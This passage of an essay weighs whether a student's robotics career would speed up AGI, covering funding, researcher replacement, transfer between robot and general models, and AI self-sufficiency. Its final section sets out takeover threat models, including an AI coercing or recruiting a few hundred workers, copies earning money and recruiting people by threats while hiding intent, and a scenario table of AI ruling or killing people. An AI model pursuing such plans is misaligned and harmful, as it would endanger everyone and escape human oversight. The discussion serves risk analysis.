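Most of this money has little to do with the research that the student on the EA Forum had in mind. In Javaheri's breakdown, defence and security received $8 billion, mostly for drones, and industrial robots received $5.9 billion. Robot software and AI received only $3.4 billion, and a single $600 million round for Physical Intelligence made up more than a sixth of that. For someone deciding whether to become a researcher, a rough headcount is more useful than the $40.7 billion figure. As an illustration, if a quarter of the $3.4 billion went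 on researchers who cost $400,000 a year each, it would employ about 2,100 of them for a year.

Funding has risen sharply since. F-Prime projects a total of $60.7 billion for 2026, up from a revised $22.1 billion in 2025, according to Faisal (2026) in *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*. Investors had already put in $50.7 billion by the end of September, including $16 billion for the self-driving car company Waymo. Skild AI, which makes robot foundation models, raised $1.4 billion, and Physical Intelligence raised $1 billion. About four-fifths of the money went into rounds of $100 million or more. According to data from Crunchbase, another tracking firm, robotics start-ups raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier (Institutional Investor, *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*).

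*China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* (Liao, August 2026) reports that Chinese investment in robots has overtaken American investment. By ETO's count, the number of Chinese robotics articles grew by 86% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 14% for American ones. If a norm against robotics work spread only among Americans and Europeans, it would therefore not affect a large and growing part of the field.

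### Who would have had the job

With all this investment, robotics will advance without any one researcher, but that person may still be hard to replace. A rich company that can't find enough skilled people may leave a post empty for months, so someone who takes that post adds nearly a whole researcher to the field. But when money is short and applicants are plentiful, a new researcher mostly displaces somebody else.

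A PhD place is usually of the second kind. If a department can fund five students and the fifth declines, it makes an offer to the sixth. If the fifth accepts, the sixth might go to another robotics laboratory and displace a seventh. The chain continues until someone leaves robotics or a funder pays for an extra place. If someone leaves, the field has the same number of people, and the net gain is the difference in output between the person who joined and the person who left.

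That suggests it is better to treat the 80% as the share of a researcher's useful work that a substitute would do, assuming one is certain to appear, than as the chance of a perfect substitute. The result is still 53 minutes. But if an average person would have taken the exceptional researcher's place, the field would have lost 19/20 of their contribution, and the speed-up would be about 3.5 days rather than 1.8. A 50% chance of replacement is therefore rather high for someone who really is 20 times as productive as the average, unless a rival of similar talent would have taken the same post.

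What the displaced candidate does next can matter as much as what the new researcher does. If the runner-up for a robotics job joins a company building general AI instead, taking the job has indirectly sped up general AI, but if the runner-up goes into alignment research, taking the job has done some good. An applicant rarely knows who the runner-up is, so it is reasonable to leave this effect out of the estimate. Someone choosing between job offers in a small field may know, though, and should then include it.

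The calculation also changes for anyone advising many people. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 effective researchers stay out of robotics for ten years because a movement asks them to. If 80% of them are replaced, progress slows by about 18 days. If none are, the delay is about three months. Replacement probably becomes harder as more people leave, because the next-best candidates run out. People who write career guides therefore can't dismiss the effect of their advice, even though each reader's own choice hardly matters.

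### When the average misleads

All these calculations count only the labour a researcher adds. Some people have their effect instead by changing how everyone else works or how much money the field has.

The clearest example of one researcher making a large difference is a widely copied method. Suppose a new training method makes the whole field 10% faster, and another team would have found it six months later. The inventor has brought robotics forward by about 18 days, around 500 times what the average researcher contributes over ten years. Whether someone else would have filled the inventor's job matters little, because the effect depends on how soon someone else would have had the same idea. In a crowded area, that could be a matter of weeks. Continual learning research could well produce such a method.

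Releasing a dataset or a model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download can expand the field by letting in people who could not have afforded to build their own. If a release allows the equivalent of 200 extra researchers to work on the problem for a year before someone else publishes something comparable, the illustrative gain is 3.7 days. Researchers cannot undo a release once other people have copies.

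Founders and impressive demonstrations affect how much money investors put into robotics. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reviews a failed forecast that investment in humanoid robots would fall because companies were struggling to find products customers wanted. Instead, investment roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, with Figure raising more than $1 billion of it. Investors were betting that foundation models would turn robots into a general platform, whether or not the robots were selling yet, so a convincing video may be worth more to a company than a paying customer.

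Some of the money would have gone to robotics anyway, because investors who miss one robot company often back another. Suppose a demonstration helps a company raise $1 billion, and 5% of that would otherwise have gone outside robotics. That adds $50 million to the $3.4 billion that Javaheri counts for robot software and AI in 2025. If effort rises in proportion to money, and returns are again 0.5, a year of the extra funding brings progress forward by about 2.7 days. By this crude calculation, a founder or a good publicist could speed up progress more than a researcher with 20 times the average output.

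The 53 minutes is an average across all researchers. A typical researcher changes less than that, and a few change far more. If one of the anonymous experts from 2022 was right that a few top people account for a large share of progress, most of the expected effect of a robotics career comes from a small chance of being one of them. Most of the possible harm comes from that same chance, so a student who hopes to invent something important can't rely on the average to show that the work is harmless.

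### If AGI can work the robots

The third step, expiry, depends on when AI can do the research and how much of today's work will still be useful then. Damon Binder's argument implies that a lot of it won't be. He points out that people already operate cranes, fly drones and perform surgery remotely, so an AI able to do any remote job could do these too, given suitable machines. Remote work also requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job, and a system with these skills could learn to run most machines.

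Binder considers two difficulties. The first is that large models are too slow to guide a hand moment by moment, but developers can pair them with fast controllers, as several robotics companies already do, or run the models at many times human speed. The second is that skilled manual workers know things they can't put into words. Binder replies that the same is true of office work, so AGI would have to be good at picking up such knowledge anyway. He adds that once one copy of the AI had learned a trade, the others might not need to.

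Binder then asks how much physical work an economy would need if its only purpose were to build more robots, computer chips, power plants and factories. He starts with figures on what each American industry buys from the others and removes everything this economy could do without, such as restaurants and most other services. He splits the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, an American database of what each job involves, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

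| What the task requires | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Nothing physical: a remote worker could do it, or nobody needs to | just over half |
| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring or inspecting | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

Half of the manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the machines. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction. The remaining 18% is in equipment maintenance and repair occupations, where the work is harder to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Binder has not graded each task, and he bases his claim that machines could do most of the construction work on a general look at what it involves. These percentages are better evidence of how much work is manual than of how soon robots could do it.

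Part of Binder's conclusion follows from the definition of AGI. If steering a robot from another room counts as remote work, then AGI can steer robots. It is unclear whether AI that can do every office job will arrive at about the same time as AI that can steer a robot well. Binder thinks it will, because he expects the skills to overlap. The evidence so far is mixed. Language models can already crudely choose a robot arm's next action, fly a drone and program a robot dog, but robot models still fail most tasks that are truly new to them.

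If Binder is right, today's robotics research will do less good and less harm than it otherwise would. A better way to fold laundry or wire a cabinet would be useful only until AGI arrives, because AGI would work it out unaided or find something better. Researchers can worry less that their grasping algorithm will one day help a misaligned AGI handle physical objects, since the AGI could write its own. They should also have less hope that the algorithm will bring cheap care for the elderly, especially if AGI is only a few years away.

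An AGI can design a better controller in an afternoon, but it can't produce a million robot arms that quickly. Binder expects robot production to grow very rapidly, but he also expects a shortage of machines to limit that growth for several years. He suggests that if AGI arrives in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work, with a large industry ready to make more. Research that leads companies to build factories and install robots earlier therefore adds physical capacity that AGI could not immediately produce itself.

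### Many problems rather than one

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory called Convergent Robotics to study the safety of physical AI, argue that acting in the physical world takes many separate abilities. They argue that AI will acquire these gradually, as people deploy models in more and more real settings and train them on what happens there. They therefore reject the idea that superintelligent language models will simply "solve" robotics, as if it were a single problem.

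This is a good reason not to assume that all robotics research will become obsolete at the same time. Work on moving boxes through a tidy warehouse may be obsolete long before work on reaching a connector that nobody can see, which Binder himself lists among the tasks that would take longest to automate. The same point is weaker as a reply to his main claim, because he accepts that AGI would need many kinds of machine and a period of trial and error. He thinks this is ordinary engineering, which AGI would speed up.

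More importantly, Alt and colleagues argue that people can still decide, during the transition, what future robots will be like, and the calculation in minutes doesn't measure that. A researcher who doesn't change the date when robots can cook might still affect whether the standard design has a reliable way to stop the robot. One person's influence over such things is even harder to estimate than their effect on speed. But a standard that thousands of companies have built into their machines may outlast the research that produced it.

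### AI as a robotics researcher

AI already does some of a roboticist's research work, including tasks that used to take a student weeks. The rules for ICRA 2026 describe AI editing as common practice, require authors to disclose any AI-generated text, images, figures or code, and forbid listing a tool such as ChatGPT as an author. Robohub recommends language models for summarising papers and collecting numbers from them, and Binder mentions people using them to design parts for 3D printing.

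AI will probably speed up some parts of the job much more than others. It can write control software, analyse results and run simulated experiments. But someone or something still has to run the robot, and testing whether a gripper survives a month of use takes a month. Suppose that physical testing that can't be hurried takes up 30% of a research project's time, and that AI makes the rest almost instantaneous. Research would then go a little over three times as fast, and a head start of 53 minutes would shrink to about 16 minutes. Running more robots in parallel would shrink it further, as would better simulators, which AI may help to build.

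So AI is likely to take over the robotics work that can be done at a desk first. The student wanted to work on theoretical robotics, which is largely mathematics, code and simulation, and would need several years of training before contributing much. Someone who builds hardware or collects recordings from real homes has longer before AI can do the whole job.

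## Whether robotics research speeds up general AI

Those 53 minutes matter to someone who fears AGI if part of the progress carries over to AI without a body. Researchers call this transfer, and it can also go from language models to robots. The student on the EA Forum worried about methods transferring. Robots also produce recordings of the physical world that could become training data for general models, and a robotics boom could draw money and people into AI as a whole.

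The effect of money and talent is the hardest to measure, and even its direction is unclear. So far, investors have mostly come to robotics because of progress in AI. Colossus, a publication about investing, reports that six start-ups received over 35% of all robotics venture funding in 2024, when investors were betting that the AI behind chatbots could make robots equally flexible. Robotics companies slow general AI slightly when they hire engineers away from AI laboratories, but speed it up when they train engineers who later join one. Robotics would speed up general AI more directly if robot owners started paying for general models to control their machines, because their fees would help fund AGI.

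### Does intelligence need a body?

The embodiment hypothesis is the idea that an agent learns some abilities best, or can only learn them, by acting in the world. Rodney Brooks, who much later criticised humanoids, was one of its strongest defenders. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, and he built insect-like robots to show how much a machine could do with hardly any internal model of its surroundings. The psychologists Linda Smith and Michael Gasser argued for the hypothesis from child development in 2005. A baby who turns a cup over sees it from different sides, feels its weight and learns which changes its own hand caused.

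A 1963 experiment supports them. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a small carousel where one kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to put out its paws as it neared a surface.

Acting also helps an agent tell cause from coincidence. An agent that only watches learns P(y | x), how often y occurs when x does, while one that acts can learn P(y | do(x)), the chance of y when it brings about x itself. For example, open umbrellas are common when it rains, but a robot that opened one at random times would find that this doesn't make rain more likely. A robot can run such experiments repeatedly.

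But an agent can intervene and observe the result without a body, as a language model does when it writes a program, runs it and reads the error message. Language models are the main evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, since they learned to write software and solve mathematical problems without a body.

The weaker claim that a body matters for physical skills is still plausible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that pretraining on images, text and video does not specify how far a particular robot can reach, what its motors can do or what happens when it touches something. This should reassure the student, because if having a body mainly helps an AI learn physical skills, robotics research would do little to improve an AI that does all its work through a computer.

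### From the web to robots

Training on web data helps robots. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2, trained on web images and text as well as robot recordings, succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Newer experiments also find a benefit, though it is uneven.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine open vision-language models into robot controllers. They added less than 1% new parameters to each, trained them all the same way and tested them in three simulators. Without web pretraining, performance collapsed in two of the three. But among the pretrained models, those better at answering questions about images were clearly better at control in only one simulator. In another, the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) succeeded 60.4% of the time and the largest (31 billion) 44.8%.

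Much of the difficulty was in the part of the model that processes images. When the team kept this part fixed during robot training, one model's success rate fell from 48% to 24%. Keeping the numbers that represent words fixed made little difference. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports a similar pattern on real robots, where a larger vision-language model did not always help. Of the three models tested, only PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt.

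In August 2026, *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (ameliakmichael) argued that frontier models past some threshold might start to control robots themselves. A month later, there was evidence that one frontier model could do this.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on all 42 tasks in the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, with 50 attempts at each. Astra received camera images and chose where the grippers should go next, and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. The team gave it no robot training for the test. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% with the same set-up.

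| What the tasks test | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did best on tasks where the main challenge was understanding what to do, such as solving an equation or classifying objects from a description, and did badly when the robot had to move precisely. The comparison somewhat favoured Astra, which received a written outline of each task's stages that the robot models did not have. Manifold AI's specialised model has since taken first place on the benchmark. On real arms, Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware, and the team stopped after 33 trials.

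General AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on a real two-armed robot, with 20 attempts at each of six tasks. The title refers to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods backed by more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. But the scores include partial credit, and the strongest models reached only 45–48% and seldom finished the task in most of the six tests. Scores that high can double only once more before reaching the 100% maximum, so the trend can't last long on this test.

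A model can be good at spatial reasoning but bad at controlling a robot. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten general models. Qwen-Max nearly matched Astra on spatial reasoning (68.9% against 69.4%) but completed only 9.3% of manipulation tasks, while Astra completed 41.8%.

It is unclear why Astra is so much better than its predecessors. OpenAI has disclosed little about its training, which may have included robot recordings, so Astra's ability may not come entirely from web data. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) suggests that general models already have much of the ability to control robots, and that a more intuitive way of giving commands and a single demonstration can help them use it. In the RoboDojo tests, though, a single demonstration did not improve Astra's overall results.

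### From robots to general models

There is much less evidence that robot data helps general models, and some evidence that it harms them. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained the general model Qwen3-VL on robot movements alone. Its score on a simple test of whether an object appears in a picture fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the score doesn't show how much it still knew. Mixing in an equal amount of general data did not prevent the decline.

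This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a neural network learned before. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that training on robot actions can erode a model's general reasoning. Robotics teams mostly try to limit this loss. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes adding general images and text, 3.4% of the total data, to protect what the model already knew. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (*Actions as Language*, 2025) wrote robot commands as ordinary phrases, such as an instruction to move forward a few centimetres, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Their model kept over 85% of its original performance on questions about images.

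Training on more robot data made one model better at controlling robots without improving its other abilities. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 5,310 hours of recordings from robots and hand-held grippers, mixed with general questions about images. Its success rate on unfamiliar simulated tasks rose from 3.2% to 17.8%, but its scores on four other tests fell.

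| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU: questions with images from many academic subjects | 58.6% | 53.1% |
| ERQA: reasoning about physical scenes and robot actions | 47.3% | 41.0% |
| CV-Bench 2D: visual perception | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| CV-Bench 3D: perception of depth and distance | 92.6% | 87.6% |

The fall on ERQA is the most surprising, because ERQA tests the kind of reasoning that robot data might have improved. Guo and colleagues did not report a run on the general data alone, so the robot data may not be the only cause.

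The best evidence for transfer from robots comes from research that uses robot recordings to train models to answer questions instead of producing movements. *RoboReason* (2026) describes generating questions about space and time from such recordings. Small models trained on these questions improved at spatial and robotics reasoning, and improved more with more data. *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that after joint training on spatial and general data, a model scored the same as or slightly higher than before on general tests.

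These gains may be narrow. In the VLM4VLA experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 667,000 questions drawn from robot recordings. It became 60% better at similar questions, but a robot controller built from it performed slightly worse than one built from the original model. None of this work shows robot data improving a model's programming, mathematics or scientific research, which are much closer to what general AI needs.

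Robot data is also scarce. Guo and colleagues' recordings produced about 2.3 billion tokens (pieces of text) for the model to learn to write. At the same number of tokens per hour, even the 100,000 hours of data used to train Xiaomi's robot model would yield only about 43 billion, or 0.3% of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024. This count excludes the images, which contain most of the physical information, so it understates what robots could add.

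All of these experiments on robot data used fairly small models, and larger ones might behave differently. In 2023, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM-E lost 87% of its language-generation performance during training that included robot data, but the 562-billion-parameter version lost only 4%. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that videos of people helped a robot model only after it had trained on enough varied robot data. The videos could then nearly double its performance in situations that only they had shown. Robot data might likewise start to help general reasoning at some larger scale, but that is speculation.

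### Ideas can transfer when data does not

These experiments provide little evidence about the student's worry, because they test whether robot data transfers, and the student would be contributing methods, not data. Methods have also mostly moved from language models to robots, including the transformer architecture, next-token prediction and pretraining one large model for many tasks.

The clearest examples of robotics research speeding up general AI are nearly a decade old. In 2017, OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial, error and reward. They tested it on simulated walking robots and Atari games. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two video clips looked better. OpenAI later combined the two methods to train ChatGPT.

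Few ideas have moved from robotics to language models, but two that did mattered a great deal. It's less clear that robotics deserves the credit. Neither of the teams that developed them was mainly trying to build better robots, and both also used Atari games, so they would probably have developed the methods without robotics.

Epoch AI found that the largest manipulation models train with about 1% of frontier compute, which suggests that robotics isn't a major reason for building data centres. But low compute use doesn't rule out a large effect on general AI. PPO took very little compute to invent, and it changed how companies used enormous amounts of it. Still, AI companies are more likely than robotics groups to find a general method first, because having more compute lets them try more ideas and check which ones still work on large models.

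A small chance of a rare idea could matter more than a researcher's ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of any speed-up in robotics carries over to general AI. The average researcher, who speeds up robotics by 53 minutes, would then bring AGI forward by about 32 seconds. Suppose the researcher also has a one in 1,000 chance of inventing a method that makes progress in general AI 2% faster, six months before anyone else would have found it. The invention would bring AGI forward by about 3.7 days, so the expected effect of that chance is about five minutes, ten times that of the researcher's ordinary work.

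### Two shared problems

Continual learning is one of the likeliest places for such an idea, because catastrophic forgetting affects every kind of neural network. Let L_A be a network's error on its old tasks and L_B its error on a new one. A training step changes the weights by −η∇L_B, where η is a small number and ∇L_B is the direction in which the new error rises fastest. To a first approximation, the old error then changes by

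ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the formula's value is positive, and learning the new task makes the network worse at the old ones. The formula is the same whether the new task is folding towels or handling insurance claims. A method that reliably prevented forgetting could let an AI learn a job over several months, as a new employee does, and would plausibly remove a bottleneck to AGI.

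Sample-efficient reinforcement learning, which means learning from few attempts, is similar. Roboticists need it most, but AI companies would also save money if a model needed fewer attempts to learn a programming task.

There are still reasons to doubt that a roboticist would make the decisive advance. AI companies want continual learning for their own products, and they can test a method on thousands of software agents, while a roboticist has to wait for a robot arm to reset between trials. Models may also adapt well enough without continual learning. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra correct its own mistakes during a task by taking in what had happened, with no change to its weights. Continual learning might also be very useful but not enough to produce AGI.

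The other shared problem is building a world model, which estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world will be in state s′ after an agent takes action a in state s. An agent could use one to compare plans before acting, whether the state describes a messy kitchen or a company's accounts.

The general idea transfers more easily than the models roboticists build. A network that learns to predict video of a moving towel learns a lot about cloth, but little that would help it with accounting. Such models do not yet transfer well even within robotics. In Guo and colleagues' tests, two of them, including NVIDIA's DreamZero, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts at simulated tasks they had not trained for. Roboticists also borrowed from video generators to build these models, so robotics has mostly benefited from progress elsewhere in AI rather than contributed to it here.

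### Which robotics work is most likely to transfer

The bottleneck test from the 2022 survey is easier to apply to specific kinds of robotics work than to robotics as a whole. This ranking, from least to most likely to speed up AI without a body, is a judgement based on the evidence above, because nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Kind of work | Likely transfer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
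| Grippers and motors | Almost none | AI without a body has no use for them |
| Safety-rated hardware | Almost none | Force limits and emergency stops apply to machines |
| Teleoperation data | Low | It mostly teaches movements, and can damage general skills |
| Simulation | Low to moderate | Most of it is specialised physics, but software agents can also practise in virtual worlds |
| Robot-specific architectures | Low to moderate | Fast control is mainly a robot's problem, though ways to run models faster may spread |
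| World models | Moderate | Planning is a general problem, but predicting video is only a small part of it |
| Continual learning | High | Forgetting limits every kind of neural network |

Each row covers work that varies widely in how much it could help general AI. A more accurate model of friction will hardly help a chatbot, but a system that generates endless varied worlds for agents to practise in might help a great deal. Teleoperation recordings become more useful to general models when someone turns them into questions about spatial relationships.

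The ranking could also change if general models become the usual way to control robots. Most improvements have so far stayed in separate robot models, but someone who helps Astra's successors learn to use a robot arm would be working on a general model. Robotics benchmarks would also matter more, because they would give AI companies a target and a way to measure progress.

Whether progress in robot control brings AGI closer depends largely on how AGI is defined. If AGI must be able to steer robots, as Binder assumes, almost any such progress does. But an AI that could do every remote job except steering robots could already write software and carry out research, and better robot control would not make it arrive sooner.

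### The student's plan

Most robotics jobs probably have a negligible effect on when AGI arrives. Continual learning, the student's chosen topic, is one of the main exceptions, and the student wants to work on theory, which leaves out many of the details that tie a method to robots, so the worry in the original post was reasonable. Still, a typical paper on continual learning in robots will change very little, because most papers have little effect and AI companies are likely to solve the general problem first.

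The student can judge a project by asking whether its method would also be useful for a software agent. A method that helps a robot arm adjust to heavier loads would not help a chatbot much. Working on it would still involve continual learning and plenty of mathematics, so the student might enjoy it just as much. If a method would work for almost any AI, the student should judge it as they would the same research at an AI company.

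## What capable robots add to the danger from misaligned AI

The central argument against a career in robotics research is that the work could make AGI more dangerous even if it did nothing to make AGI arrive sooner. Today's AI depends on people to make its chips, repair its data centers and run the power stations that supply its electricity. A misaligned system that killed or disabled everyone would soon lose power. Any system able to plan a takeover could presumably work this out, so it would have a reason to keep people alive and working, whatever its goals were. Robots that could do the same work would remove that reason.

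Dangerous actions are also harder to take when people have to carry them out. Coefficient Giving points out that AI now causes physical harm mostly through people, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. For example, power station staff can refuse a harmful order that a robot would obey.

### What AI would need to survive without people

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes what full independence would mean. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human being suddenly dropped dead. The population includes the machinery that supports it, so the definition covers a great deal of physical work. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, goes through the main parts of it:

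- keeping the power stations running and repairing the buildings that house the chips
- mining high-purity quartz and turning it into silicon wafers
- etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light
- putting up new data centres and new sources of power
- building and maintaining the robots that do all of this.

The AI systems could grow for a while without more hardware by making their software efficient enough to run more copies on the same chips. Once they ran out of efficiency gains, they would have to expand physically. Over a longer period, they would also need to replace raw materials that became scarce, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

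Chips may be the hardest part. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes a plan for a self-sustaining robot industry on the Moon that would develop over six generations of manufacturing. The robots would start with gases, water and crude alloys, and would make all their own electronics only in the sixth generation.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI could run the electricity grid, but people still ran it. If those people all died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots to replace them before the power failed. Cotra doubts that deployment would lag behind capability for long, because chip and AI companies would race to automate their own work. She expects regulation, habit and physical obstacles to delay them by no more than a couple of years. Still, a million robots at work in mines and factories might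 make AI less dependent on people in a way that a laboratory demonstration doesn't.

A team at RAND, an American research organisation, also concluded that an AI would have to manage without people to cause human extinction. The team began sceptical, Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. After looking at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, they decided that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. They thought an AI could succeed only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, and got people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep going without human support, because some people would survive the initial collapse. Good robots would make this last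 condition much easier to meet.

### Ten years or fifty

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

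Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their control systems, in which case better AI would quickly make existing bodies more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, particularly the hands, for much the same reasons as Brooks. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 with the same simulated arms, which supports Cotra's view because only the AI had changed. But Astra still failed most tasks that needed precision.

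Lee is also worried about wear. A human body can work for decades and heals from minor injuries, but hardly anyone will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. An AI with no people to help it would need robots that could repair each other fast enough to keep the fleet running. Suppose a robot works for M hours between breakdowns and each repair takes R hours of robot labour, including the work of making the parts. Repairs then take up a fraction R/M of the fleet's working time. If R is 30 hours, for illustration, that fraction is 3% for robots that last 1,000 hours and 30% for robots that last 100 hours. If they last less than 30 hours, the fleet can't keep itself going.

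Fairly unreliable robots could therefore support an AI population if there were enough of them. Lee grants that an AI that needed only 1,000 bodies could use humanoids that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. But he thinks it would need far more, probably tens of millions. Far fewer humanoids exist, and Cotra believes manufacturers are producing only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

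Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Someone will still have to crawl under a floor to connect a cable, or fix a machine at a particular mine in Chile. These people would be scattered around the world, and an AI that lost them would be in trouble even if robots did nearly everything else.

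Suppose that keeping AI running takes 50 kinds of physical job, and that each has a 98% chance of being fully automated by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that robots can do all 50 by then is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. But Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of the difficult jobs at around the same time, just as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions together. If so, the chances are not independent, and the probability could be much closer to 98%.

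A better welding robot automates one job, but zero-shot generalisation could help with all the odd jobs that nobody has found worth automating. The research that most interests the student on the EA Forum is therefore also the research most likely to end AI's dependence on people.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because chip production is profitable and can't keep up with demand. She also expects future AI to be good at learning an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automation would speed up the factories much, since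 they have probably automated most of the routine work already, but he agrees that companies will try to automate more of the work.

Lee bases his forecast largely on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars also took longer than people expected. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo had reached 15 American cities by August, and that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for.

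These cases are good evidence about how long it takes to build factories, win permits and make a service profitable, but weaker evidence about how long the engineering will take, because the companies relied on human engineers and Cotra expects AI to do most of that work. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that AI will first take over AI research and then learn skills such as mining and electrical engineering from far less data. After that, the remaining work would mostly be deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. If she is right, the number of robots will matter more than today's control software, as Binder's argument also implies.

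Neither forecast is based on a job-by-job study of the work that keeps AI running. Cotra wants someone to do such a study and to track how many people AI still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions today. Lee would watch humanoids in particular, and would shorten his forecast if they became cheap, reliable and numerous, even if their hands were still bad.

### Taking control while people still do the work

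AI could rely on people's work without needing their consent, as kings have relied on farmers who seldom held power. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work.

Cotra raised with Lee the possibility that people with no special training could wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work while an AI with the needed expertise told them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them, while Lee thought the scattered jobs would add up to far more.

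Robots can add to the danger long before AI is fully self-sufficient, by reducing the number of people whose cooperation it needs. A large workforce is hard to coerce. If an AI needed 30 million people, it would have to keep much of a normal society going to feed, house and train them, and the workers could strike or sabotage the machines. An AI that needed only 500 people could threaten them or find 500 who were willing.

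An AI might also get help by persuading or paying people. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. To estimate how many AI workers there could be, he assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then use the same amount of computation to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Together, the copies could earn money, recruit people through promises or threats, and have those people rent property and servers for them. They could also steer machines remotely.

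Karnofsky's numbers are rough, and he assumes that the copies would work together against humanity. But his argument doesn't depend on any advance in robotics, because people would do the physical work. Coefficient Giving notes that a few people who came to believe an AI system was sentient have already tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. Recruiting a few vulnerable people is still far from controlling a workforce.

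Cotra thinks tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves could make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots do, and that a superintelligent system might direct the laboratory research that leads to them. She finds it hard to argue that the chance of this is very low. Lee thinks such machines might take decades to develop, even with a lot of very capable AI. The AI would need people or robots to do the early laboratory work, so it would still depend on human help for a time.

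The table sorts the main scenarios by whether they need capable robots. It partly follows *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, which distinguishes AI killing everyone from AI ruling over everyone.

| Scenario | Does it need capable robots? |
|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that also destroys the AI | No |
| AI rules over people who keep working for it | No, though robots would reduce the number of people it had to control |
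| AI gains power through people, then has them build robots | Not at first, but it does before it can do without people |
| AI turns robots against their owners | Yes, and people must already have put them into use |
| AI kills everyone and survives | Yes, or a substitute such as self-copying biological machines |

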